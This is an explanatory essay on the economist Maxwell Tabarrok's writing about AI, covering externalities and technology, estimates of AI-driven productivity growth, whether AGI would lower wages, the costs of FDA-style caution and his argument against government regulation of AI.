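# Maxwell Tabarrok on AI: economic growth, abundance and the costs of caution

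## Tabarrok's view of progress and technology

Maxwell (Max) Tabarrok is a doctoral student in economics at Harvard who writes Maximum Progress, a blog about technology and economic growth. He is not the economist Alex Tabarrok, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution.

Since 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok has written several essays on questions about artificial intelligence (AI), including how much growth it could bring and how far people can trust governments to control it. Much of the debate about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. People who fear AGI usually distinguish misuse, where people use AI to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's network, from misalignment, where AI acts on its own against human interests. Tabarrok approaches these questions with a general view of what technology does for people.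 He set out that view most directly in a March 2025 essay that discusses coal smoke, disease and other old problems but does not mention AI.

### Background and progress studies

Tabarrok earned a degree in economics and mathematics at the University of Virginia, according to FEE's author page *Maxwell Tabarrok*, and then researched metascience, the study of how science works, at Dartmouth College. Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Max Tabarrok* still lists the Dartmouth job, but Harvard Economics' page *Maxwell Tabarrok* now lists him as a Ph.D. candidate. He had finished the first year of the program by July 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Endangered Species Act Reduces Housing* (2026).

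A paper by Tabarrok in the *Journal of Public Economics* prompted that report. When the US government lists a species as endangered, builders face new costs and legal risks, but only where the species lives. Tabarrok therefore compared housing permits inside a species' habitat with permits in nearby areas outside it, before and after each listing. He found that an additional listing reduced annual permits by about 10 percent of the number issued in an average place. He estimated the national loss at roughly 6.3 million homes between 1980 and 2024, or 4 percent of the housing stock. The national figure is less certain than the local one because it depends on how much building moved elsewhere. The paper is not about AI, but the kind of loss it measures, what people would have built if a rule had not stopped them, matters a great deal in his other work.

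Tabarrok belongs to the progress studies movement, which studies the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress in order to speed it up. The movement got its name in 2019, when Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called for a "new science of progress" in *The Atlantic*. *Abundance of what?* (Lindsey, 2025) describes it as more right-leaning than the "abundance" movement, which identifies many of the same problems and proposes similar remedies. The Roots of Progress Institute, where Tabarrok was a fellow, runs programs for people who write about progress.

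In his profile at the Roots of Progress Institute, Tabarrok says two observations drew him to the study of progress. The first is the immense rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution, which the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calls "the Great Fact". The second is the later slowdown in growth, "the Great Stagnation", which Tabarrok blames on poor policy. He concludes that better policy can speed growth up, and that the gains compound. Max Daniel (2021) illustrates the scale in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*. Over 500 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles about 14 times and one growing at 3 percent about 21 times, which leaves the second roughly a hundred times richer.

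Policy may not have caused the slowdown. Daniel says the movement also worries that ideas are getting harder to find. If that is the main cause, the same reforms would produce less growth than Tabarrok hopes.

Daniel wrote the comparison to explain a disagreement with longtermists in effective altruism, people who try to do the most good and give great weight to the far future. Both sides admire the Industrial Revolution. Longtermists also count the hydrogen bomb as a turning point, and they worry more about progress going catastrophically wrong than about it stopping. Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress movement, accepted this description but doubted that slowing down makes people safer. He thought more knowledge, technology and wealth may be the best protection against catastrophe. Tabarrok's 2025 essay offers historical material to support a claim like Crawford's, although Tabarrok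 was writing about much smaller dangers.

### Coal smoke and the limits of coordination

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who chose it. A factory owner pays for coal but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbors, so the owner burns too much. A scientist whose discovery helps millions of people earns almost nothing from them, so the world gets too few discoveries. The textbook remedies are for governments to tax the harm and subsidize the benefit, or to make it easier for the people affected to bargain with each other.

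Both remedies are forms of coordination. In *Most Externalities are Solved with Technology, Not Coordination*, Tabarrok (2025) says economists rely on them too heavily. He argues that institutions often fail to correct externalities and sometimes make them worse, and that the harm usually shrinks only after someone invents a technology that makes the socially better choice cheap or privately attractive.

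His main case is Pittsburgh, the "smoky city", which in the early 20th century burned coal for steel, heat and light. Campaigners pressed for cleaner air for decades, and in 1941 the city passed an ordinance that required households to use treated coal, a cleaner fuel or a special burner. The city delayed enforcement until 1947 to help wartime production, and it made concessions to industry because many local jobs depended on coal. Meanwhile, electric lamps replaced lamps that burned coal gas, diesel locomotives replaced coal-fired ones, and a new pipeline brought natural gas. Utility revenue from natural gas rose from $67 million in 1938 to $140 million ten years later. Hours of heavy smoke had been falling well before 1941. Tabarrok cites Joel Tarr and Karen Clay of Carnegie Mellon University, who credit the switch to gas, rather than public policy, with the city's first period of clean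 air.

Smoke began to decline before the ordinance existed, which is good evidence for Tabarrok's reading. Some of his other evidence is weaker. Revenue is a loose measure of how much gas people burned, because US consumer prices rose by about 70 percent over the same decade. The city also enforced the ordinance while gas use was growing, and a household could obey the law by switching to gas, so the two causes are hard to separate. Tabarrok grants that the ordinance may have helped. He also writes that national energy use from coal peaked in the 1920s, apart from a brief postwar spike. That was true for half a century, but American power stations later burned so much coal that national use peaked in the 2000s, even though new fuels had replaced coal in Pittsburgh's homes and trains.

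Tabarrok puts more weight on a second argument, which would hold even if Pittsburgh's politicians had done everything right. With the techniques of 1905, the city could have dirty air and plenty of energy, clean air and very little energy, or something in between. Economists call the boundary of the attainable combinations the production possibilities frontier. With perfect coordination, the city would have chosen the best point on that frontier, but even that point was bad. Natural gas moved the frontier, so the city could have both more energy and cleaner air.

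To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a unit of energy is worth $10 to its user. Making it from coal costs the user $4 and does $8 of damage to the neighbors, while making it from gas does no damage.

| Energy source | Gain to the user | Damage to neighbors | Net result for the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $6 | $8 | −$2 |
| No energy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Gas costing $5 | $5 | $0 | $5 |
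| Gas costing $3 | $7 | $0 | $7 |

While coal is the only fuel, coordination can at best stop people from burning it, which lifts the city from a loss of $2 to zero. Gas lifts it to $5 or $7, depending on the price of gas. At $3, people switch by themselves because they gain more from gas than from coal. At $5, the city would still be far better off with gas, but each user would rather keep burning coal, so somebody has to tax or ban it. An invention can therefore make a much better outcome possible without bringing it about. Tabarrok's claim about the frontier holds at both prices, but his claim that technology usually solves such problems without much help from law holds in this example only at $3.

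Vaccines are his other leading example. Before them, even perfectly organized societies had to choose between living in small, scattered settlements and suffering frequent epidemics. Vaccines let people live in large cities without constant death from infection. Tabarrok gives many more examples, including synthetic fertilizer, which freed farmers from exhausted soil and a dwindling supply of guano, and the car, which replaced Manhattan's 130,000 working horses, each of which produced 45 pounds of manure a day.

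### Exceptions and critics

Tabarrok names leaded gasoline as a contrasting case, in which a clean technology needed a law to be adopted. Engineers invented the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust, but drivers and carmakers had no private reason to pay for it, as with the clean option at $5 in the example above. Government emissions rules forced the change, and by Tabarrok's account they spared the public decades of lead pollution.

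Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought such cases were more common than Tabarrok allows. One of them, Johannes, asked what justified the word "most" in the title, since it would probably be just as easy to list problems that people solved mainly through laws and social norms. Vasco, who defended the essay, knew of no systematic analysis. The objection is a good one, since Tabarrok chose his examples because they fit. Supporting "most" would require listing externalities without looking at how each one ended, then estimating how much of the improvement came from technology and how much from rules. Johannes also pointed out that places with the same technology differ widely in how well their societies function, which is hard to explain if institutions matter little.

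Another reader, titotal, disputed the idea that technology is independent of politics. Tabarrok predicts that cheap solar power will do what a carbon tax has not. But solar panels were once very expensive, and they became cheap after decades of government research funding and subsidies, motivated in large part by environmental concern. Titotal's other example was CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemists found substitutes, but it took regulation and international agreement to make companies use them. Vasco agreed with titotal that technology and coordination each need the other, and concluded that nobody can analyze them separately. That is a fair description of solar power, but it goes too far as a general claim, since the falling smoke in Pittsburgh before 1941 is evidence about one of them alone.

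Tabarrok's brief example of whales fits his thesis badly. He writes that controls on whaling mostly failed and that kerosene and petroleum lubricants made whale oil unnecessary. Kerosene did replace whale oil in lamps in the 19th century, but whalers with engine-driven ships and explosive harpoons killed far more whales in the 20th century than ever before. Governments eventually agreed on a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986.

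New technology had made the hunting easier, and it has also created new externalities. Leaded gasoline and CFCs, for example, were celebrated inventions, and the same chemist, Thomas Midgley, led the work on both. Tabarrok acknowledges that cars have significant externalities of their own, but he does not ask how often a new technology brings a harm as large as the one it removes, which matters more for AI than the question in his title.

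### Invention as an undersupplied good

Tabarrok's most important concession is that technology "is a big externality problem" too. Inventors collect only a small part of the value they create, so private investors put too little money into invention. He had called research "the world's most important externality" in the title of a November 2023 essay, which appears on his profile page, *Maxwell Tabarrok*. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations. At that rate, an idea that costs $1 million to develop pays for itself only if it is worth about $50 million to the world. Investors would pass over ideas worth $5 million or $20 million, even though these would also be well worth developing.

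Tabarrok wants coordination here, and he considers social and political support for invention important, though he warns that badly designed subsidies can do harm. By contrast, Foldvary and Hammer argued a decade earlier, in *How Advances in Technology Keep Reducing Interventionist Policy Rationales* (2015), that technological progress keeps making the usual economic grounds for government intervention obsolete.

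Tabarrok has examined one case in detail for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Bacteria are growing resistant to antibiotics, and a promising alternative is antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that punch holes in bacterial membranes. Machine learning could predict which chains will work, but there is too little data. One of the best databases holds fewer than 4,000 sequences, while Google's protein-folding program AlphaFold was trained on more than 100,000 protein structures. Researchers also seldom publish their failures, which are needed to train a model to predict what does not work. IFP's *How Scientific Incentives Stalled the Fight Against Antibiotic Resistance* (2024) explains why nobody produces the missing data. Anyone can copy an open dataset for free, so a drug company cannot earn back the cost of making one, and a company that did make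 a dataset would keep it secret. Universities and funding agencies reward striking new results over the slow work of testing a million sequences.

In IFP's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (2025), Tabarrok proposes that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, pay for a database of a million tested peptides, for less than $350 million over about five years. By comparison, treating just six drug-resistant infections costs the United States around $4.6 billion a year. He cites as precedent a public program that spent $764 million working out protein structures, which later became essential training data for AlphaFold. This is very close to titotal's point about solar panels, that the technology that solves the problem depends on earlier coordination.

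Together, these claims imply that delaying or blocking innovation does serious harm. Tabarrok does not draw this conclusion in the 2025 essay, so the reasoning here is a reconstruction. New technology removes many harms that laws and bargaining leave in place, but markets already produce too little of it. A rule that delays an invention makes that shortage worse, and most of the loss falls on people who would have benefited without paying the inventor. This loss, which economists call a forgone benefit, is easy to overlook because the people who miss out rarely know it. If inventors keep 2 percent of an invention's value, a regulator who weighs a product's danger only against the company's lost profit leaves out the other 98 percent.

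The reasoning applies to inventions on average, but a regulator has to decide about one at a time. A 1920s official who applied it to leaded gasoline would have counted the large benefits to drivers and approved the product. A regulator must weigh each technology's benefits against its harms to outsiders. For AI, those harms include misuse and misalignment, and people disagree about their size far more than they do about the harm from coal smoke.

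## How much growth AI could bring and what happens to wages

People disagree about the size of AI's benefits as well as its harms. One of the lowest estimates by a prominent economist comes from a 2024 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tabarrok published a critique the same year. Their dispute is about total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined. TFP is the usual measure of technological progress because it rises only when the same workers and machines produce more.

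### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in TFP equals the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. If cleaning made up 10 percent of all costs and a new machine made it 20 percent cheaper, TFP would rise by about 2 percent.

Tabarrok's critique sets out the numbers. About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those, or tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP. In experiments, AI tools made workers about 30 percent more productive. Labor is about half of costs, so the saving is about 15 percent.

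0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

That is about 0.7 percent more TFP after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. (Acemoglu's own figure is 0.66 percent, and the difference is rounding.) In a $30 trillion economy, it would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the ten years, but it would be almost invisible in growth statistics. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

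Tabarrok considers the multiplication a reasonable place to start, but he objects to assuming that results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models released in 2022 and 2023, will hold for ten years. He points out that few people in 2018 would have listed graphic design or creative writing among the jobs most exposed to AI, and a few years later both were near the top. Defining exposure also takes judgment. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies, counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

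The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If AI affected 40 percent of tasks, companies could profitably automate half of those, and the saving was 30 percent, the same formula would give 6 percent over ten years, almost nine times as much. That would be a large gain for a rich country, but far less than the explosive growth some people expect from AGI. Growth that fast would have to come from effects Acemoglu left out.

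### The missing channels

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways. His estimate counts two of them, taking over people's tasks and helping people do their tasks better. Tabarrok's main complaint is that Acemoglu gives hardly any argument for dismissing the other two or the possibility that AI speeds up science.

One omission is better machines for work that machines already do. Tabarrok says most growth in the second industrial revolution came from such improvements, as electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved processes that were already mechanical. Acemoglu leaves them out because generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier digital technology automated. Tabarrok replies that the transformer, the design behind chatbots, also helps to train robots, drive cars and detect credit card fraud. The omission also matters for workers because, in Acemoglu's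 model, improving existing machines always raises wages, while automating human tasks can lower them.

Acemoglu also left out new tasks and products, although he had written that these could do more for wages and productivity than cheaper versions of existing ones. He did discuss harmful new products, such as manipulative advertising. Drawing on studies of social media, he calculated that they might raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. He included neither figure in his total, but Tabarrok objects that he considered only harmful products. A 2024 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, also called *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, made a similar criticism and added that much of the gain may come from weak companies closing, as happens when a country opens to trade.

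These are good reasons to read 0.66 percent as an estimate of one part of AI's effect. They do not show how large the rest is, and Tabarrok does not estimate the total. Acemoglu can fairly answer that nobody knows how to measure tasks that do not exist yet.

Science may be the largest omission, because discoveries raise output and higher output pays for more research. Tabarrok thought that even a milder change, in which more fields come to rely on computing power, could double productivity growth. Acemoglu considered large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years. Events have favored Tabarrok on this point. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. However, a theorem adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses it, and a new drug needs years of trials, so Acemoglu could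 be wrong about science and still be roughly right about output in 2034.

### Productivity figures for 2026

US productivity statistics do not yet settle how much growth AI could bring. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the late 1940s. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, though only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That one quarter is weak evidence of faster growth, because the other three must have averaged about 1.6 percent for the whole year to come out at 2.1 percent.

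These figures also measure output per hour of labor, which rises when companies buy more equipment even if TFP stays the same, and companies have spent heavily on data centers. The effect Acemoglu estimates, 0.07 points a year, would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the figures. They therefore cannot confirm his estimate, but they show that explosive growth has not begun.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the information sector, which includes software, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to raise productivity there first. The timing fits Tabarrok's view but does not prove that AI caused the faster growth.

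Faster growth would not necessarily help everyone. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. This is a scenario, not a forecast. Tabarrok wrote two essays in early 2025 on the question it raises, whether AI could lower some people's wages even as the economy grows faster.

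### Labor's share of income

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that human work would keep its value even if AI could do every task people now do. He first cites labor's share of income, the fraction of output that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. He says this share has stayed at 50 to 60 percent for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the work people did in 1800.

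He gives four reasons why automation has not pushed the share down:

- Cheaper products leave people with more to spend. The printing press made each author far more productive, and demand for books grew so much that the number of authors rose as well. When food became cheap, people spent the savings on things like cars and clothes, which other workers made.
- Automation makes investment more profitable, so each worker ends up with more equipment. Electronic computers replaced the clerks who did calculations by hand, but made secretaries, engineers and stock traders more productive.
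- Some new machines replace old machines. Tractors replaced horse-drawn plows, which raised incomes without taking over a human task.
- Automation creates work, such as maintaining the machines. It also leaves people available, which encourages inventors to find uses for them.

Labor's share of income has been less steady than Tabarrok suggests. The data company Haver Analytics finds that it fell from 69 to 61 percent in US private business between 2000 and 2022, after decades of little change. On Haver's measure, AI had not caused a further decline by early 2026. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the official series, which uses a different definition, stood at 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since it began in 1947. Tabarrok attributes the decline since the 1990s to mismeasurement, because employers now pay more in health care and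 pensions. That cannot explain the official figure, which already includes employers' contributions to such benefits.

However, pay can rise even when labor's share of output falls. A worker who produces $100,000 a year and receives 60 percent earns $60,000. If output rises to $150,000 and the share falls to 50 percent, the worker earns $75,000. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a working paper from MIT, estimates that the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that lowered the share raised output by more. So Tabarrok could be wrong about the steady share but right that automation has been good for workers. It is harder to say whether this would continue with AGI, because all the earlier machines left plenty of tasks that only people could do.

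### Comparative advantage and the horses

In the January essay, Tabarrok answered that ordinary workers have already faced competitors who were better at everything. Over three centuries, population growth, transport and communications added tens or hundreds of millions of people to each worker's labor market, many of them more able. Less skilled workers remained employable, and their incomes rose a great deal.

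He explained this by comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else does it better. A professor might be faster than anyone on an assembly line but would have to give up teaching time to work there, so the factory hires someone with less to give up. Tabarrok argued that AGIs would face limits too, so they would specialize and trade with people.

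Readers asked why comparative advantage had not saved horses. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived, yet most lost their jobs and their numbers collapsed. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three differences between horses and people.

The first depends on the idea of a perfect substitute, an input that replaces another at the same fixed rate in every task. Tabarrok says engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything horses did. AI is uneven, and might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. Even college graduates and people without degrees are not perfect substitutes, and they have far more in common than a person and an AI. When two inputs are imperfect substitutes, having more of one makes the other more productive, because each can do more of what it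 is relatively good at. Tabarrok acknowledges that this does not guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people produce may fall faster than their output rises.

Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and equipment. Food prices have plummeted, but farmers still earn a living because tractors let each of them grow far more.

Third, he argues that people will own the AIs and spend much of the income on things other people make. As some products become nearly free, spending tends to move to those that are hard to automate, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Google saves its users a lot of time, but they spend the extra income on restaurants and health care. Some buyers will also prefer handmade goods, and laws will reserve some jobs for people, though Tabarrok does not want his case to depend on either.

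The essay also corrects the January one. Tabarrok now says that wages rose as the labor force grew mainly because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, rather than because of comparative advantage. This is a better account of the history, but it removes the January essay's main reason for thinking that trade with more capable AIs would protect wages.

### Why guaranteed work may not pay a living wage

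Suppose, using Tabarrok's figures, that an AI does as much programming in an hour as 1,000 people, and as much economics as two. To do the economics work a person does in an hour, the AI gives up 500 human hours' worth of programming. A person who can do either job gives up only one hour of programming. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in economics, and if AIs are scarce, they will all be programming.

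The person's wage depends on the price of AI, which Tabarrok's figures do not include. An employer will not pay a human economist more than the price of the half hour an AI needs to do the same work. The table assumes that anyone can rent as much AI as they want at the stated price and that buyers do not care whether a human or an AI does the work.

| Price of an hour of AI | Most a human economist can earn per hour | Most a human programmer can earn per hour |
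|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | $1 |
| $100 | $50 | $0.10 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.001 |

In every row the person should choose economics, which pays 500 times as much as programming. Comparative advantage is equally strong at $500 an hour and at 50 cents. It determines which job a person should do, but not whether the job pays enough to live on. The limit applies to whatever task a person does best relative to AI, so it holds even though AI and people are imperfect substitutes here.

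Cody, a commenter on the first essay, made this point in general terms. He argued that AI need only be plentiful and cost less than keeping a person alive to make human work nearly worthless. Vasco, who had shared the essay, replied that professional chess players still earn a living, even though chess programs are cheaper and better than the best of them. But chess is an exception to the table because spectators want to watch people play. If AI is cheap and good at everything, Tabarrok has to rely more on such preferences than he would like.

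Fifty cents might still buy a lot if AI made everything else cheap. Whether people could live on it would depend on the prices of food, housing and energy.

### Barnett's case for very low wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard equation for output, Y = A L^a K^b, where A is technology, L is labor and K is capital. The exponents a and b set how much output rises with more labor or capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output added by one more worker. Barnett treats AGIs as additional labor. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, ten times as much labor with no extra capital would reduce wages by about 60 percent, because more workers would share the same factories and roads.

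If capital also grew tenfold, wages would return to where they started, but nobody can manufacture more land. If the equation includes land with an exponent of 0.1, and capital's exponent is reduced to 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labor and capital would lower wages by about 21 percent. Technology would have to improve by about 26 percent to make up for it. In Barnett's worst case, AGIs bid up the price of land and energy until a person's wage no longer buys enough food. Wages normally cannot stay that low for long, because workers die and labor becomes scarce. With AGIs doing the work, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AGI.

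Barnett thinks technology could keep wages rising for many years after AGI is widely used. He is pessimistic about the long run because physical limits constrain invention. If productivity grew 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, output per unit of input would multiply by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Physical limits that distant do little to support the 20-year estimate, which must depend on AGIs multiplying faster than factories, power stations and other equipment.

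Tabarrok objects that Barnett's model makes AI a perfect substitute for people. That is a fair criticism of the equation, but the example above raises the same worry without that assumption. Tabarrok and Barnett mainly disagree about whether technology and human spending habits will raise the value of people's work faster than cheap AI lowers it. Trammell and Korinek, who survey the economics of AI, conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

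### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out a case between these two in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AGI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, or compute, and that compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live entertainment is probably supplementary. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

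In this economy, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute the worker saves. The economist in the table saves half an hour of AI time and earns the value of that half hour. Supplementary work that AI never takes over pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker, since otherwise someone would automate it. Wages remain above zero but stop rising with output. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, so ten billion people together perform at most 10^28. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54. Labor's share of income therefore tends to zero, which contradicts Tabarrok's prediction that the forces of the past will keep it steady.

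Nevertheless, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining a group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. They would earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole must earn at least as much outside it. If the human economist earns only 50 cents an hour in such a world, prices must be low too. But people with particular skills can still lose badly even if total wages don't fall, especially if AI suddenly learns to do their work.

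The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needs land and energy, it has to compete for them with the AGI economy, which is Barnett's concern. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both. He argues that even if it did not, wages and land rents combined would still rise. A worker who owned no land could still be worse off, because that total can rise while wages fall.

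Restrepo's model gives more support to Tabarrok's argument about technology. In a version where AI also does science, technology improves as compute grows. If compute grows by 20 percent a year, and ideas get harder to find at a rate that makes technology grow half as fast, then technology improves by 10 percent a year and output grows by 30 percent. Production workers' wages rise by 10 percent a year, which is very fast by historical standards, while their share of income shrinks toward zero.

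### When Tabarrok says his argument fails

Tabarrok calls his case plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical proof. He says it could fail if AI's intelligence stops improving while robotics advances quickly, which would bring AIs closer to being perfect substitutes for people. The worst outcome would be fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without adding much to growth. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes the same point about machines only slightly better than people, which displace workers but hardly lower prices. By that reasoning, workers should hope that AI is vastly better at whatever it takes over, as long as important tasks remain for people.

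Tabarrok's other worry is that a product only AI can make could stay expensive and take up much of everyone's income. His example is a virtual world where people spend most of their lives competing for AI-made status goods. He thinks both outcomes are possible but unlikely, and that neither would be as bad as the mass poverty others predict.

Tabarrok's critics worry most about cheap AI that is good at everything, but he does not list it as a way his argument could fail. Barnett himself does not think such AI has to lead to poverty, because people could live on investments, government payments or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. Tabarrok also assumes that people will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on each other. But someone with no savings who lives on wages owns none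 of the AIs, so their standard of living would depend on how governments and owners chose to share the income.

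## The costs of caution and the case against government control of AI

If AI could make people much richer and healthier, rules that delay it also delay those benefits. Regulators may give this loss too little weight because of omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting. Some laws follow the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a new technology until somebody shows it is safe.

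*The Proactionary Principle*, a critic's account, traces the precautionary principle to German environmental policy and notes that it appeared in the 1992 Rio Declaration. In its weaker versions, the principle is only that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. This allows a government to act on incomplete evidence without requiring it to ban everything uncertain or make developers prove that their technology is safe. The Atlas Society, which opposes the principle, sees little practical difference between the weak and strong versions because it believes both place that burden of proof on developers.

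Technology Liberation Front's *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019) says the precautionary principle cost lives when Japan turned away from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, and when opponents delayed Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), also from Technology Liberation Front, treats the principle as one of two possible defaults for AI policy. Tabarrok does not use the term in his essays on drugs, government and AI, but he writes about omission bias and argues against the kind of delay that the strong form of the principle would produce.

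### What drug regulation costs

His clearest examples come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* describes how demanding more tests delays good drugs and makes some drugs so expensive to test that companies never develop them. An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect a scandal, while one who delays a good drug rarely hears complaints.

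In *Contra Scott on Abolishing the FDA* (2023), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, Tabarrok compared the harm from allowing a dangerous drug with the harm from delaying a good one. Thalidomide, a nausea drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of them born with severe defects. Pfizer asked the FDA to authorize its Covid-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020, and the agency did so on December 11. Tabarrok estimated that approval on Monday, November 23, would have saved at least 10,000 lives, so by his count three weeks of ordinary delay did more harm than the worst drug disaster in history.

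The estimate is plausible but rough. The country had only a few million doses in mid-December, so short supply would have limited an earlier rollout too. The comparison also leaves out the disasters that regulation prevents. Thalidomide harmed few American children because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it. A fair count would include both the children she protected and the patients who die during a delay, even though nobody can name those children or most of those patients.

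Thalidomide is a weaker objection to the reform Tabarrok proposed in February 2024, which would return the FDA to its rules of 1960, because Kelsey blocked thalidomide under those rules. The agency would still require safety tests, but companies could sell a drug without proving that it works if it carried a large red warning label. The 2023 essay was less clear because, as a reader pointed out, it also called for limiting the agency's mandatory powers to labeling, which would leave it unable to ban a dangerous drug. Another reader doubted that the 2024 plan would save much money, because finding a rare but deadly side effect can take a larger trial than showing that a drug works.

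In *Surgery Works Well Without The FDA*, Tabarrok (2024) uses surgery as an example of what medicine might look like with less regulation. No federal agency has to approve a new surgical technique, although the FDA does regulate surgical devices. Patients can hardly judge the work because they are unconscious, yet results keep improving. In Scotland, the death rate among emergency general surgery patients in hospital fell by more than two-thirds between 1997 and 2016. Tabarrok also cites a 39 percent fall in US deaths from medical and surgical complications between 1999 and 2009, but that figure is for people aged 85 and over, and the fall was 28 percent for people aged 45 to 64. Marginal Revolution's *Surgery is Not FDA Regulated* (2024) endorsed the comparison but granted that it does not prove less regulation would be better.

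A reader called David T thought dietary supplements were a closer match for unregulated drugs. Another, NickLaing, made an objection more relevant to AI, that a surgeon usually learns quickly when an operation has failed, but a drug's harm can take years to appear. Reason's *Precautionary Principle* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that people progress by trial and error, and criticizes the strong principle for permitting "only trials without errors". That is a good argument when errors show up early and people can recover from them, as with a chatbot's bad translation, but losing control of a very capable AI might not be that kind of error.

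### Future people and the retiring farmer

In *Why Governments Can't be Trusted to Protect the Long-run Future* (November 2023), Tabarrok argues that even a government that counted forgone benefits correctly might neglect the distant future. He says a government can handle externalities such as coal smoke when it governs both the polluters and their neighbors, because it needs taxes and votes from both. But a temporal externality falls on people in the future, who cannot vote, so he expects governments to borrow too much and do too little about climate change. In *R&D is a Huge Externality*, he uses the same reasoning to explain why they spend too little on research, which by one estimate returns $14 for every dollar.

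He argues that markets do better because prices reflect expectations about the future. A farmer about to retire could exhaust the soil for a few last big harvests, but buyers would then pay less for the land. In an invented example, a farm earns $10,000 a year and sells for 20 times that, or $200,000. Overfarming brings in an extra $15,000 before the sale but cuts later earnings to $7,000 a year. The sale price falls to $140,000, so the farmer ends up $45,000 worse off. A politician running the same farm at the end of a term would get credit for the harvests but bear none of the loss in the land's value.

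This reasoning does not extend to extinction. The farmer is careful because damage lowers the price of something the farmer owns and can sell. Extinction leaves no buyer, and most of what it destroys never belonged to the company responsible. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and rushing out a product would raise its value by 10 percent but create a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The company's expected value would rise to 0.99 × $1.1 trillion, or about $1.09 trillion, so investors who care only about money should approve. The gamble would also kill 80 million people on average, and the share price leaves out nearly all of that loss. The owners would die too, which gives them a personal reason to be careful, but politicians have the same reason.

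### The argument against AI regulation

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) applies this view of government to AI. He grants that private incentives are far from perfect, that competition may push AI forward too fast, and that governments might set some reasonable rules against misuse. But he argues that government involvement is justified only if governments can reliably improve on what companies do, and he doubts that they can.

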